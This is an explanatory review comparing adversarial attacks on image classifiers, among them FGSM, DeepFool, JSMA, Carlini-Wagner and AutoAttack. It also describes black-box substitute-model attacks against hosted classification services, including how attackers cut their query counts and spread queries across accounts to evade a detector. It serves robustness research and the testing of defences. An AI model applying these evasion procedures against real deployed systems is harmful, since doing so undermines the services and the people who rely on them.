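| JSMA | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 4 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.111 to 0.122 |

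The last row gives ranges because that attack accepts any successful perturbation below its final threshold. Every attack comes within 10% of the best possible result in its own norm but can do poorly in another. JSMA's perturbation, for example, is 4.5 times as large as FGSM's in L∞. The differences within each norm are small here because the classifier is linear, and they are much larger on real networks.

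### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images. FGSM and its iterative version use a fixed budget ε, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class. They counted an attack as a success whenever the classifier assigned the target class, however large the change to the image.

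The table shows average sizes on CIFAR10, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Attack | Measure | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Pixels | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | Pixels | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | Pixels | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.85 | – | – |
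| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative FGSM | L∞ | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

JSMA changed four to eight times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack for random target classes. Counting colour channels instead of pixels cannot explain this gap. Even if the Carlini-Wagner attack changed all three channels in each of its 13 pixels, it would have changed 39 values, still fewer than JSMA's 58.

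FGSM reached a randomly chosen target class on only half of the pictures, even though it could use any ε. Its average distortion of 0.029 leaves out the pictures on which it failed. Iterative FGSM, which takes many steps instead of one, always succeeded and had an average distortion of 0.014, compared with 0.013 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the easiest target class, iterative FGSM did better than Carlini-Wagner. Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every norm and dataset is therefore slightly too strong.

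On ImageNet, the untargeted L2 sizes were 0.32 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. FGSM, iterative FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack all scored 0.004 in the untargeted test. That is a single 8-bit level, so the test could not separate them. Random target classes did:

| Attack | Success | Average L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100% | 0.006 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99% | 0.01 |
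| FGSM | 2% | 0.064 |

The L0 attack also always succeeded on ImageNet, changing an average of 410 pixels when the target was a random class and 5,200 when it was the least likely class. JSMA's search over pixel pairs was too large to run on ImageNet.

Some features of the experiment favour Carlini and Wagner's attacks. They ran the rival attacks themselves, using their own versions of DeepFool and both forms of FGSM, and a modified library version of JSMA. For the easiest class, they attacked all nine wrong classes and kept the best result, but ran DeepFool only once. Their CIFAR10 network also misclassified about 20% of the pictures before any attack, and these count as changes of zero in the easiest-class column. Without them, the L2 attack's average would be about 0.21 instead of 0.17. That is still about a quarter of DeepFool's 0.85, even if DeepFool's average contains no such zeros.

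### DeepFool and FGSM in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the 2013 L-BFGS search. Sizes in this table are the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS | DeepFool time | FGSM time | L-BFGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 110 ms | 20 ms | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50 ms | 10 ms | over 2 s |
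| NIN, CIFAR10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 220 ms | 50 ms | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | 510 ms | 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | 800 ms | 80 ms | – |

FGSM's perturbations were four to five times as large as DeepFool's on CIFAR10, and 13 and 25 times as large on ImageNet. DeepFool took four to ten times as long as FGSM, but it was more than 30 times as fast as L-BFGS and produced slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS did.

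The comparison exaggerates FGSM's weakness. It measures the L2 size of each change, while FGSM limits the L∞ size. The team also used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the pictures, so FGSM changed easy pictures as much as hard ones. In the four-pixel example, where FGSM uses the smallest ε that works for that picture, the L2 size of its change is only 9% larger than DeepFool's.

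### A test by a team with no attack of its own

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran all four attacks in *Feature Squeezing* to test a method for detecting adversarial examples, so they had no reason to favour any of them. They attacked the first 100 test images that each network classified correctly. The targeted attacks in this CIFAR10 table aimed at the class listed after the correct one.

| Attack | Targeted | Success | L∞ | L2 | Pixels changed | Seconds per picture |
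|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 0.02 |
| Iterative FGSM | No | 92% | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | No | 98% | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| JSMA | Yes | 100% | 0.896 | 4.954 | 7.9% | 8.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Yes | 100% | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 10.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Yes | 100% | 0.012 | 0.446 | 99.0% | 225 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Yes | 100% | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% | 367 |

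The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed about a quarter as many pixels as JSMA. On MNIST, it made the classifier output the next class for every image, while JSMA did so for 71% of them.

The L2 results of Xu and colleagues agree less well with those of 2016. They found that DeepFool's perturbations were shorter than those of the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas in 2016 DeepFool's were 2.6 times as long when the Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at random classes. The networks differed, and Xu and colleagues used the original DeepFool program, not a reimplementation. They also appear to have run the Carlini-Wagner attack with a positive κ, which lengthens the perturbation. Their network gave the target class an average probability of 97.9%, but with κ = 0 the attack ends near a tie, where that probability is about 50% at most. The size of DeepFool's disadvantage is therefore uncertain.

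Running times depend heavily on how the attack is programmed. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L0 attack was two to ten times slower than their optimised JSMA, but in this test it was 44 times slower than the library version of JSMA. They declined to publish exact times because only some of their programs, including the L2 program but not the L0 or L∞ programs, could attack many pictures at once. This probably explains much of the difference between 10 seconds and several minutes.

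### AttackBench

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, is a fairer comparison because it gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and scores each on the same scale, where 100% means matching the best known result. The averages below cover five CIFAR10 networks, including the three in the table. The network with masked gradients has a defence that makes its gradients much less useful to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist.

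| Attack | Norm | Undefended | Hardened | Masked gradients | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | L2 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | L2 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% | 40.6% |
| FGSM, L2 version (Foolbox) | L2 | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | L2 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | L∞ | 61.0% | 94.9% | 81.4% | 63.0% |
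| DeepFool (Foolbox) | L∞ | 67.0% | 59.7% | 0.9% | 46.8% |
| FGSM (Foolbox) | L∞ | 56.2% | 60.3% | 51.8% | 62.9% |
| Iterative FGSM (Foolbox) | L∞ | 98.4% | 98.0% | 83.5% | 94.6% |

In L2, the Carlini-Wagner attack is clearly the best of the four. In L∞, it scores about the same on average as plain FGSM and far below iterative FGSM. Its L∞ average is low partly because it scored only 0.6% on one network. The limit on passes may also have lowered its score, since it needs a new optimisation for each threshold. But iterative FGSM did better on all five networks.

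A success rate alone can mislead. In L2, DeepFool fooled the network with masked gradients on every picture, but its perturbations were so large that it scored 0.9%. Misleadingly small gradients near the picture probably make DeepFool take a huge step, which it never shortens.

AttackBench does not settle the L0 ranking because its results include neither JSMA nor the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. Among the L0 attacks it tests, the newer σ-zero leads with an average of 98.4% on CIFAR10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

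Nearly all of the highest-scoring attacks in AttackBench normalise the gradient, so the length of a step does not depend on how steep the loss is. None of them keeps the same step size throughout, and few use Adam, the optimiser in the Carlini-Wagner attack. No attack scored 100%, which suggests that several attacks together can find smaller perturbations than any one of them alone.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

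AutoAttack combines several attacks in this way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. It consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
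- FAB, the successor of DeepFool, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

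The second loss builds on the Carlini-Wagner penalty. The untargeted version is

DLR = −(Z_y − the highest other logit) / (the highest logit − the third-highest logit)

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. For the four-pixel picture, with logits of 1, 0 and −1, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the lead from 1 to 10 but leaves the loss at −1/2.

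Croce and Hein ran APGD with each loss on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. Accuracy under attack averaged 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. On individual networks, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. So most of the gain over cross-entropy came from Carlini and Wagner's idea of comparing logits, and the ratio mainly prevents occasional large failures.

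Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based *RobustBench*, a public ranking that soon held more than 120 models, on AutoAttack. They also accept results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags that its estimate of robustness may be too high.

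An attack with a high success rate in this test may still be detected. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple algorithms can detect almost all AutoAttack examples at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. However, AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do better.

### Combinations of minimum-norm attacks

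Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 whether a combination of minimum-norm attacks could match AutoAttack. They drew on seven attacks, including DDN and σ-zero but not FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA or Carlini-Wagner. A selection procedure repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack would most improve the combined result relative to the computation it used. They selected the combinations on 17 hardened CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks and tested them on 13 others.

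With 12,000 passes per picture, the L2 combination reduced accuracy at the standard budget by 1.5 points more on average than AutoAttack did. In L∞, AutoAttack was still better by 0.2 points. The procedure left DDN out of the L2 combination, although DDN had ranked first in AttackBench for L2. An attack with a high average adds little if the others already find equally small perturbations on the same pictures.

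One of the seven attacks is a minimum-norm version of APGD. It initially estimates the distance to the boundary using a linear approximation, much as DeepFool does.

### Which of the four are still worth running

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, even if the method is weak. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. One CIFAR10 network already looked less robust at every L∞ budget under 4,000 passes than another did under 12,000. More passes could only have lowered the first network's accuracy further, so they could reject it after a third of the work.

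FGSM is useful as a quick check of robustness. If one gradient step fools a network on most images at the chosen perturbation budget, the network is not robust at that budget. If FGSM fails, the next step is to run PGD or AutoAttack.

DeepFool gives a quick estimate of the distance to the decision boundary on an undefended network, but its scores on defended networks are too erratic to support a claim of robustness. JSMA works as a quick check on small images, where its search over pixel pairs is manageable. σ-zero is a better choice than JSMA for measuring how few pixels an attacker must change.

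The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is the only one of the four whose distances are still informative, given a sound implementation and enough steps. DDN usually gives similar or better distances in less time, so Carlini-Wagner is most useful as a second measurement or for comparison with earlier papers. Its κ setting is also useful when the adversarial examples must fool a different model.

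## How does an attacker use a substitute for a model it can only query?

All four white-box attacks need the target model's gradients, which a company hosting a model normally keeps private. But an attacker who can send pictures to the model can train a substitute on its outputs, run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting images to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can work with only about a hundred pictures to start with.

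### What the attacker can see

The attacker sends the target model an image and gets back one label, without probabilities. The attacker does not know the model's weights, architecture or training data, but does know what kind of image it accepts and what the classes mean.

A label gives far less information than a set of probabilities. The four-pixel classifier outputs A whether A leads B by 1 or 0.01, so an attacker who changes one pixel slightly and queries again usually learns nothing about the gradient.

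Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could train a separate model on similar pictures and use it to make adversarial examples that often transferred. Training that model takes a large set of labelled pictures, which is expensive to collect. In the 2016 attack, the attacker generates most of the pictures and the target model labels them.

### Training the substitute

1. Collect a few seed pictures, for example ten of each digit.
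2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for pictures.
3. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the pictures labelled so far.
5. Make one new picture from each existing picture and add the new ones to the set.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new pictures, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The fifth step is Jacobian-based augmentation. If the target gave picture x the label y, the new picture is

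x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x))

Here F_y is the substitute's probability for class y, so ∇F_y is one row of its Jacobian. The step size λ is usually 0.1. Papernot and colleagues chose this direction because the substitute's output changes quickly along it, and they reasoned that the substitute needs more labels there. They wanted the substitute to have decision boundaries like the target's, even if its accuracy stayed low.

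Raising F_y lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the augmentation step is an FGSM step in reverse. Suppose the substitute has already copied the four-pixel classifier perfectly. The step lowers all four pixels from 0.5 to 0.4, which raises A's lead over B from 1 to 1.9 and moves the picture farther from the boundary.

Later accounts disagree about this direction. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the step produces pictures that the models are likely to assign the queried label with high confidence. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) write the formula with the loss gradient, which makes it an ordinary FGSM step towards the boundary. In the example, that step would raise every pixel to 0.6 and cut A's lead to 0.1.

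### Why random pictures make poor queries

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST pictures, so the attacker can query only a tiny fraction of them. Papernot and colleagues first tried Gaussian noise, but the substitutes failed to learn. They thought this was likely because noise does not resemble the pictures the target normally receives. The target's labels for noise give the attacker little information about where it separates a 3 from an 8.

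An experiment by Juuti and colleagues supports this. They tested an older method for copying models, which starts from random pictures and searches between them for decision boundaries. After 102,400 queries, the copy matched the target on random pictures better than any other substitute tested. On real digits, however, its agreement score was only 6.3%, compared with 95.1% for a substitute trained with Jacobian-based augmentation from 100 real digits.

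An attacker can also train a substitute without real seed pictures. *DaST* (2020) trains a second network to generate pictures that the substitute and the target classify differently, then trains the substitute to match the target's outputs on them. Against a simple MNIST model on Microsoft's Azure service, 98% of the resulting FGSM examples succeeded. The attacker used only the labels the model returned, but training the substitute took 20 million queries.

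### Reducing the number of queries

Each round of augmentation doubles the number of images. An attacker who starts with 100 seed images will have made 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. A paid service charges for these queries, and its owner may notice them.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe two refinements. One reverses the sign of λ every few rounds. After several steps in the same direction, many pixels reach 0 or 1 and clipping stops them from changing further, so the new pictures add little. Reversing the sign avoids this, and may also help because the reversed steps lead towards the boundary between classes, where labels locate that boundary more precisely.

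The other refinement, reservoir sampling, limits how many new pictures each round adds. The program goes through the existing pictures and keeps a random selection of κ of them, giving each the same chance, and augments only those. If the first σ rounds double the set of n seeds as before, the total after ρ rounds is

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

Starting from 100 seeds, three normal rounds followed by seven rounds that each add 400 new pictures take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries, compared with 102,400 for ten normal rounds.

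The table shows how often a neural-network substitute gave the same label as its target on MNIST test digits after nine rounds. The targets included a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture.

| Target | Fixed sign | Alternating sign | Alternating sign and reservoir sampling |
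|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.0% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| SVM | 79.7% | 83.8% | 77.2% |
| Decision tree | 62.8% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.8% | 85.7% | 82.5% |

Alternating the sign helped against every target except the decision tree. Adding reservoir sampling reduced that gain, and against the SVM and the decision tree, using both did worse than the original method, though with far fewer queries. The target does not need usable gradients, because the attacker only differentiates the substitute. Logistic regression also worked as a substitute, and it reached its best match with the target in fewer queries than a neural network substitute did. SVM substitutes matched only about 12% of the labels when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression model.

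Juuti and colleagues found another weakness in the augmentation. In a small two-dimensional example, new points began to overlap after the first step when retraining had changed the substitute too little. The researchers avoided much of this overlap by using iterative FGSM to move each image towards a randomly chosen class. On MNIST, this raised the transfer rate from 77.0% to 82.6% with the same number of queries.

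The regular step size can also reveal the attack. Each new picture is nearly the same distance from its source picture, whereas distances between ordinary users' pictures vary more naturally. The detector in *PRADA* checks for this pattern and detected the attack on MNIST after 120 queries, only 20 of which were synthetic. To hide 1,600 attack queries, the attacker would have needed at least 14,274 dummy queries. But the detector examines each client separately, and Papernot and colleagues had already suggested that attackers could spread their queries over several accounts.

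### From the substitute to the target

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs FGSM or JSMA on it and sends the altered images to the target. The attack can work even if the two models' gradients differ. FGSM, for example, uses only the sign of each gradient component, and some of the signs can be wrong.

Suppose that a substitute for the four-pixel classifier has the right sign for every pixel except the fourth. FGSM then raises the first three pixels and lowers the fourth, and A's lead on the target becomes

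1 − (4 + 2 + 2 − 1)ε = 1 − 7ε

The label changes at an ε of 0.143, compared with 0.111 in the white-box attack. If the substitute gets only the first sign wrong, the lead is 1 − ε. Removing it would take an ε of 1, but the pixels start at 0.5 and can move by only 0.5. A larger ε can make up for mistakes on unimportant pixels but not always for a mistake on an important one.

The transfer rate rises steeply with ε. Against an MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues had trained themselves, it was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Raising the augmentation step size λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered these rates to 10.82% and 82.07%. Juuti and colleagues, however, found that larger steps improved transfer on MNIST, so the best step size probably depends on how the attacker trains the substitute.

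### The attack on MetaMind

MetaMind was an online service that trained and hosted neural networks. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training pictures, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its architecture, weights or training method, and the service returned only labels for predictions.

The researchers trained one substitute from 150 seed digits in the MNIST test set. They trained another from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack did not depend on seeds from the same collection as the target's training data. The table shows each substitute's accuracy on MNIST test digits.

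| Seeds | No augmentation | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 24.9% | 65.4% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 18.7% | 29.8% | 40.6% | 67.0% |

The paper gives the cost as 6,400 queries, which is right for 100 seeds. Doubling 150 seeds six times would take 9,600.

The researchers then ran FGSM on each substitute with the 10,000 MNIST test digits. At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second. The second substitute, built from trackpad digits, was almost as effective even though it misclassified a third of the unaltered test digits. As ε increased, MetaMind's classifier labelled more and more of the altered digits as 4s or 8s.

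### Traffic signs

The same team also attacked a classifier that sorts 32 × 32 colour pictures of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They trained this target themselves, then trained three substitutes, two from 1,000 seed pictures and one from 500. At ε = 0.3, the transfer rates ranged from 64.24% to 69.03%. The substitute built from 500 seeds was less accurate than the others (60.12% against 71.42%), but its adversarial examples transferred about as well or better.

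This ε is on a different scale from the one for MNIST because the researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation. An ε of 0.3 therefore means 0.3 standard deviations. Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the change was at most 0.15 on the usual scale. When ε was below 0.3, the traffic-sign examples transferred better than MNIST examples with the same nominal ε, even though their pixel values changed at most half as much. The researchers attributed this to the larger number of pixel values in the traffic-sign images.

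The seed images may have helped the attacker. The traffic-sign collection contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, and Juuti and colleagues note that the 2016 experiment did not prevent photographs of the same sign from appearing in both the attacker's set and the test set.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google also offered services that trained a classifier on uploaded data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training set to each service and received models with about 92% accuracy. Amazon's service returned confidence values as well as labels, but the researchers used only the labels. They started with 100 test digits and trained a neural network and a logistic regression model as substitutes. The table shows the transfer rates for FGSM at ε = 0.3.

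| Queries | Amazon: neural network | Amazon: logistic regression | Google: neural network | Google: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With 800 queries, the simpler substitute did better against both services. Amazon's service also used logistic regression, according to its documentation, which explains the result there. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained five logistic regression models on different parts of MNIST, and over 94% of the adversarial examples made on one fooled each of the others. Google did not disclose its model type.

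With both refinements, 2,000 queries did almost as well as 6,400 in most of these tests, and better in the logistic regression attack on Google.

### FGSM or JSMA on the substitute

Papernot and colleagues compared FGSM and JSMA at the same average change per pixel. FGSM at ε = 0.4 changes every pixel by 0.4, and JSMA reaches the same average by changing 40% of the pixels by 1. They kept JSMA running after the substitute's label had changed, until it had altered the required number of pixels. Continuing past the label change makes transfer more likely, much as a higher κ does in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

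Neither FGSM nor JSMA was consistently better across nine substitute architectures. FGSM's transfer rates at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. JSMA's transfer rate averaged 14.70% when it changed 7.14% of the pixels and 55.53% when it changed 28.57%. Reducing the change to each chosen pixel from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved JSMA's transfer rate.

Comparing JSMA and FGSM at the same average change per pixel gives JSMA an advantage, because it makes a larger change in the L2 and L∞ norms. Before clipping, changing 40% of an MNIST image's pixels by 1 with JSMA gives an L2 size of 17.7, while FGSM at 0.4 gives 11.2. JSMA's L∞ size is also 2.5 times as large. Its changes to so many pixels also make digits harder for people to read. The researchers used FGSM, the faster attack, on all three hosted models.

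### How far the results of 2016 carry over

An ε of 0.3 is a large change that leaves most MNIST digits readable but would be obvious in an ordinary photograph. The hosted models were also weak for their time. They misclassified 5% to 8% of unaltered MNIST digits, while the LeNet used to test DeepFool in 2015 misclassified 1%. The researchers could not see inside the hosted models, but they had commissioned them for the experiment, so the results do not show how a company's own product would have fared.

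Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST networks with about 98% accuracy, using 102,400 queries and an ε of 64/255, or about 0.25:

| Change to the picture | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Random, of the same L∞ size | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 24.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, 11 steps | 57.4% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum, 11 steps | 40.6% |

The FGSM rate is close to the 22.35% that the original team measured on its own network at ε = 0.25. Much of the attack's weakness came from its settings. Iterative FGSM more than doubled the transfer rate. The original method also trains the substitute for only ten epochs at a fixed learning rate. When Juuti and colleagues chose these training settings by cross-validation and used dropout, which switches off random units during training, the rate for iterative FGSM rose to 77.0%. It reached 87.7% when they also used random target classes and larger augmentation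 steps.

Results also differ between target networks. In *ZOO* (2017), an MNIST target misclassified only 40.6% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.4, compared with 75.74% in the original experiment at the same ε. Both experiments used 150 seeds and a substitute with the same architecture as the target, but the original used six rounds of augmentation instead of five. When the attack in *ZOO* aimed for a chosen class, FGSM succeeded in only 7.48% of attempts.

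None of the 2016 experiments used CIFAR10. In *ZOO*, a CIFAR10 target misclassified 76.1% of FGSM examples, but ε was 0.4, almost 13 times the usual budget of 8/255. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the 2016 attack at 8/255 with a limit of 150,000 queries, and FGSM succeeded on 7.48% of images. A substitute first trained on images from an image generator reached 63.54% with the same attack and query limit, so most of the failure came from the substitute rather than FGSM.

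## What went wrong with the substitute attack on CIFAR10?

In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) built a detector of adversarial examples to test against several attacks, including one that used a substitute model. They wrote that they had no result for the substitute attack on CIFAR10 because they could not train a good substitute, and the one they trained had an accuracy below 50%. They mention this in a single sentence, and other parts of their paper contradict it.

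### The experiment

The detector makes many slightly altered copies of a network, for example by flipping the sign of a few neurons' weights, and counts how many copies label a picture differently from the original network. Attacks tend to leave a picture close to a decision boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary often changes the picture's label.

Wang and colleagues made 1,000 attempts with each of five attacks: FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the substitute attack. Their MNIST target was LeNet, with 98.3% test accuracy, and their CIFAR10 target was GoogLeNet, with 90.5%. For the MNIST substitute, they used an architecture from the 2016 attack. For CIFAR10, they used LeNet, a small network designed to read digits, to imitate the much larger GoogLeNet. They then ran FGSM on each substitute.

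Wang and colleagues' description of the setup doesn't include the transfer rate or the number of seed pictures, augmentation rounds or queries. Other teams that ran this attack in 2018 started from 150 seeds. Wang and colleagues may have done the same, but that is a guess.

### Missing in the text, present in the tables

The sentence about the missing result comes where the team reports how many adversarial examples the detector caught. Yet their tables include the substitute attack on CIFAR10 like any other:

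| CIFAR10 pictures | Number | Altered networks that changed the label | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 1,000 | 2.2% | – |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 14.1% | 0.896 |
| JSMA | 1,000 | 28.7% | 0.973 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,000 | 19.8% | 0.926 |
| DeepFool | 1,000 | 30.8% | 0.974 |
| Substitute attack | 1,000 | 10.4% | 0.874 |

The detection score is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random normal picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's average accuracy on CIFAR10 covers six kinds of examples. These must include the substitute attack, because the four white-box attacks and the pictures that GoogLeNet misclassified without any attack make only five.

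Taken literally, 1,000 valid examples from 1,000 attempts would mean a transfer rate of 100%, which is hard to believe for a substitute that the team considered too poor to use. Perhaps they kept every altered picture without checking that it fooled GoogLeNet. Pictures that GoogLeNet still classified correctly would behave much like normal ones, which could explain why the substitute attack has the lowest label change rate of the five in the table. But FGSM's rate is also low, so the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

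The case therefore shows that training the substitute failed, but whether its adversarial examples would transfer was not measured. Low accuracy alone does not show that the attack would have failed, since the substitute in the MetaMind attack misclassified a third of ordinary digits and still worked well.

Some of the same researchers had measured transfer earlier in 2018, while testing a different detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) made 500 attempts with each attack on each dataset. The substitute attack succeeded 99 times on CIFAR10 (19.8%) and 174 times on MNIST (34.8%), while white-box FGSM succeeded 129 times on CIFAR10 and 452 times on MNIST. The paper doesn't give the substitute's architecture or accuracy.

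The 99 successes are weak evidence that the CIFAR10 substitute worked. When the team made small random changes to correctly classified pictures, the target changed its label up to 24% of the time on CIFAR10, compared with less than 0.2% on MNIST. Those changes may have been larger or smaller than the attack's, but the target could have misclassified many of the 99 pictures even if the changes had been random.

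### Four other attempts

Four other teams attacked CIFAR10 classifiers through a substitute while testing defences or a new attack.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, replaced a network's last layers with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the label and have no gradients. They ran the substitute attack with 1,500 seeds and 50 epochs of training per round, up from 150 and ten in 2016. They also used two large, proven architectures, training VGG-16 to imitate AlexNet and AlexNet to imitate VGG-16. The substitutes still reached only 40% to 46% accuracy, and the team concluded that it is "very hard to train a substitute model on natural images".

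*MULDEF* (Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested a defence that keeps several versions of a network and picks one at random for each picture. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) ran the 2016 attack for comparison with its own. The target combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros to block gradients.

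Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one with the GoogLeNet target, assumed a stronger attacker, who has the target's training data. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, they trained their substitute on the whole CIFAR10 training set without augmentation.

The table gives results against targets without the defences that the teams were proposing, except that Hashemi and colleagues' target kept its thermometer encoding.

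| Study | Seeds | Rounds | Substitute | Its accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GoogLeNet target | Not given | Not given | LeNet | Below 50% | No transfer rate |
| Ding and colleagues, AlexNet target | 1,500 | 5 | VGG-16 | 46% | Fooled on 19.2% at ε = 0.03 and 47.2% at 0.1 |
| Ding and colleagues, VGG-16 target | 1,500 | 5 | AlexNet | 42% to 43% | Fooled on 13.1% at ε = 0.03 and 70.3% at 0.1 |
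| Srisakaokul and colleagues | 150 | 5 | Not given | Not given | Accuracy fell from about 80% to 70% at ε = 0.05 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 150 | 6 | Five convolutional layers | Not given | Fooled on 1% at ε = 8/255 and 69% at 64/255 |
| Multi-task study | Whole training set | None | Four convolutional layers | 78.6% | Accuracy of 61.6% at ε = 0.1 |

### Poor substitutes could still fool the target

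Ding and colleagues' results show that a substitute with less than 50% accuracy can still be useful to an attacker. At ε = 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR10 budget, an AlexNet with 42.1% accuracy produced examples that fooled VGG-16 on 70.3% of pictures. Their MNIST substitute was 70.1% accurate but fooled its target on only 45.7% of pictures at ε = 0.4. They did not test random changes of the same size, so some of the CIFAR10 errors may come from the size of the change alone. Wang and colleagues could still have measured a transfer rate for their LeNet.

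In the *MULDEF* experiment, the substitute was the weak point. With ε at 0.05 for both attacks, white-box FGSM cut the CIFAR10 target's accuracy to 14.5%, while FGSM through the substitute left it at 70.3%. On MNIST, where ε was 0.3, the substitute attack lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 70.2%.

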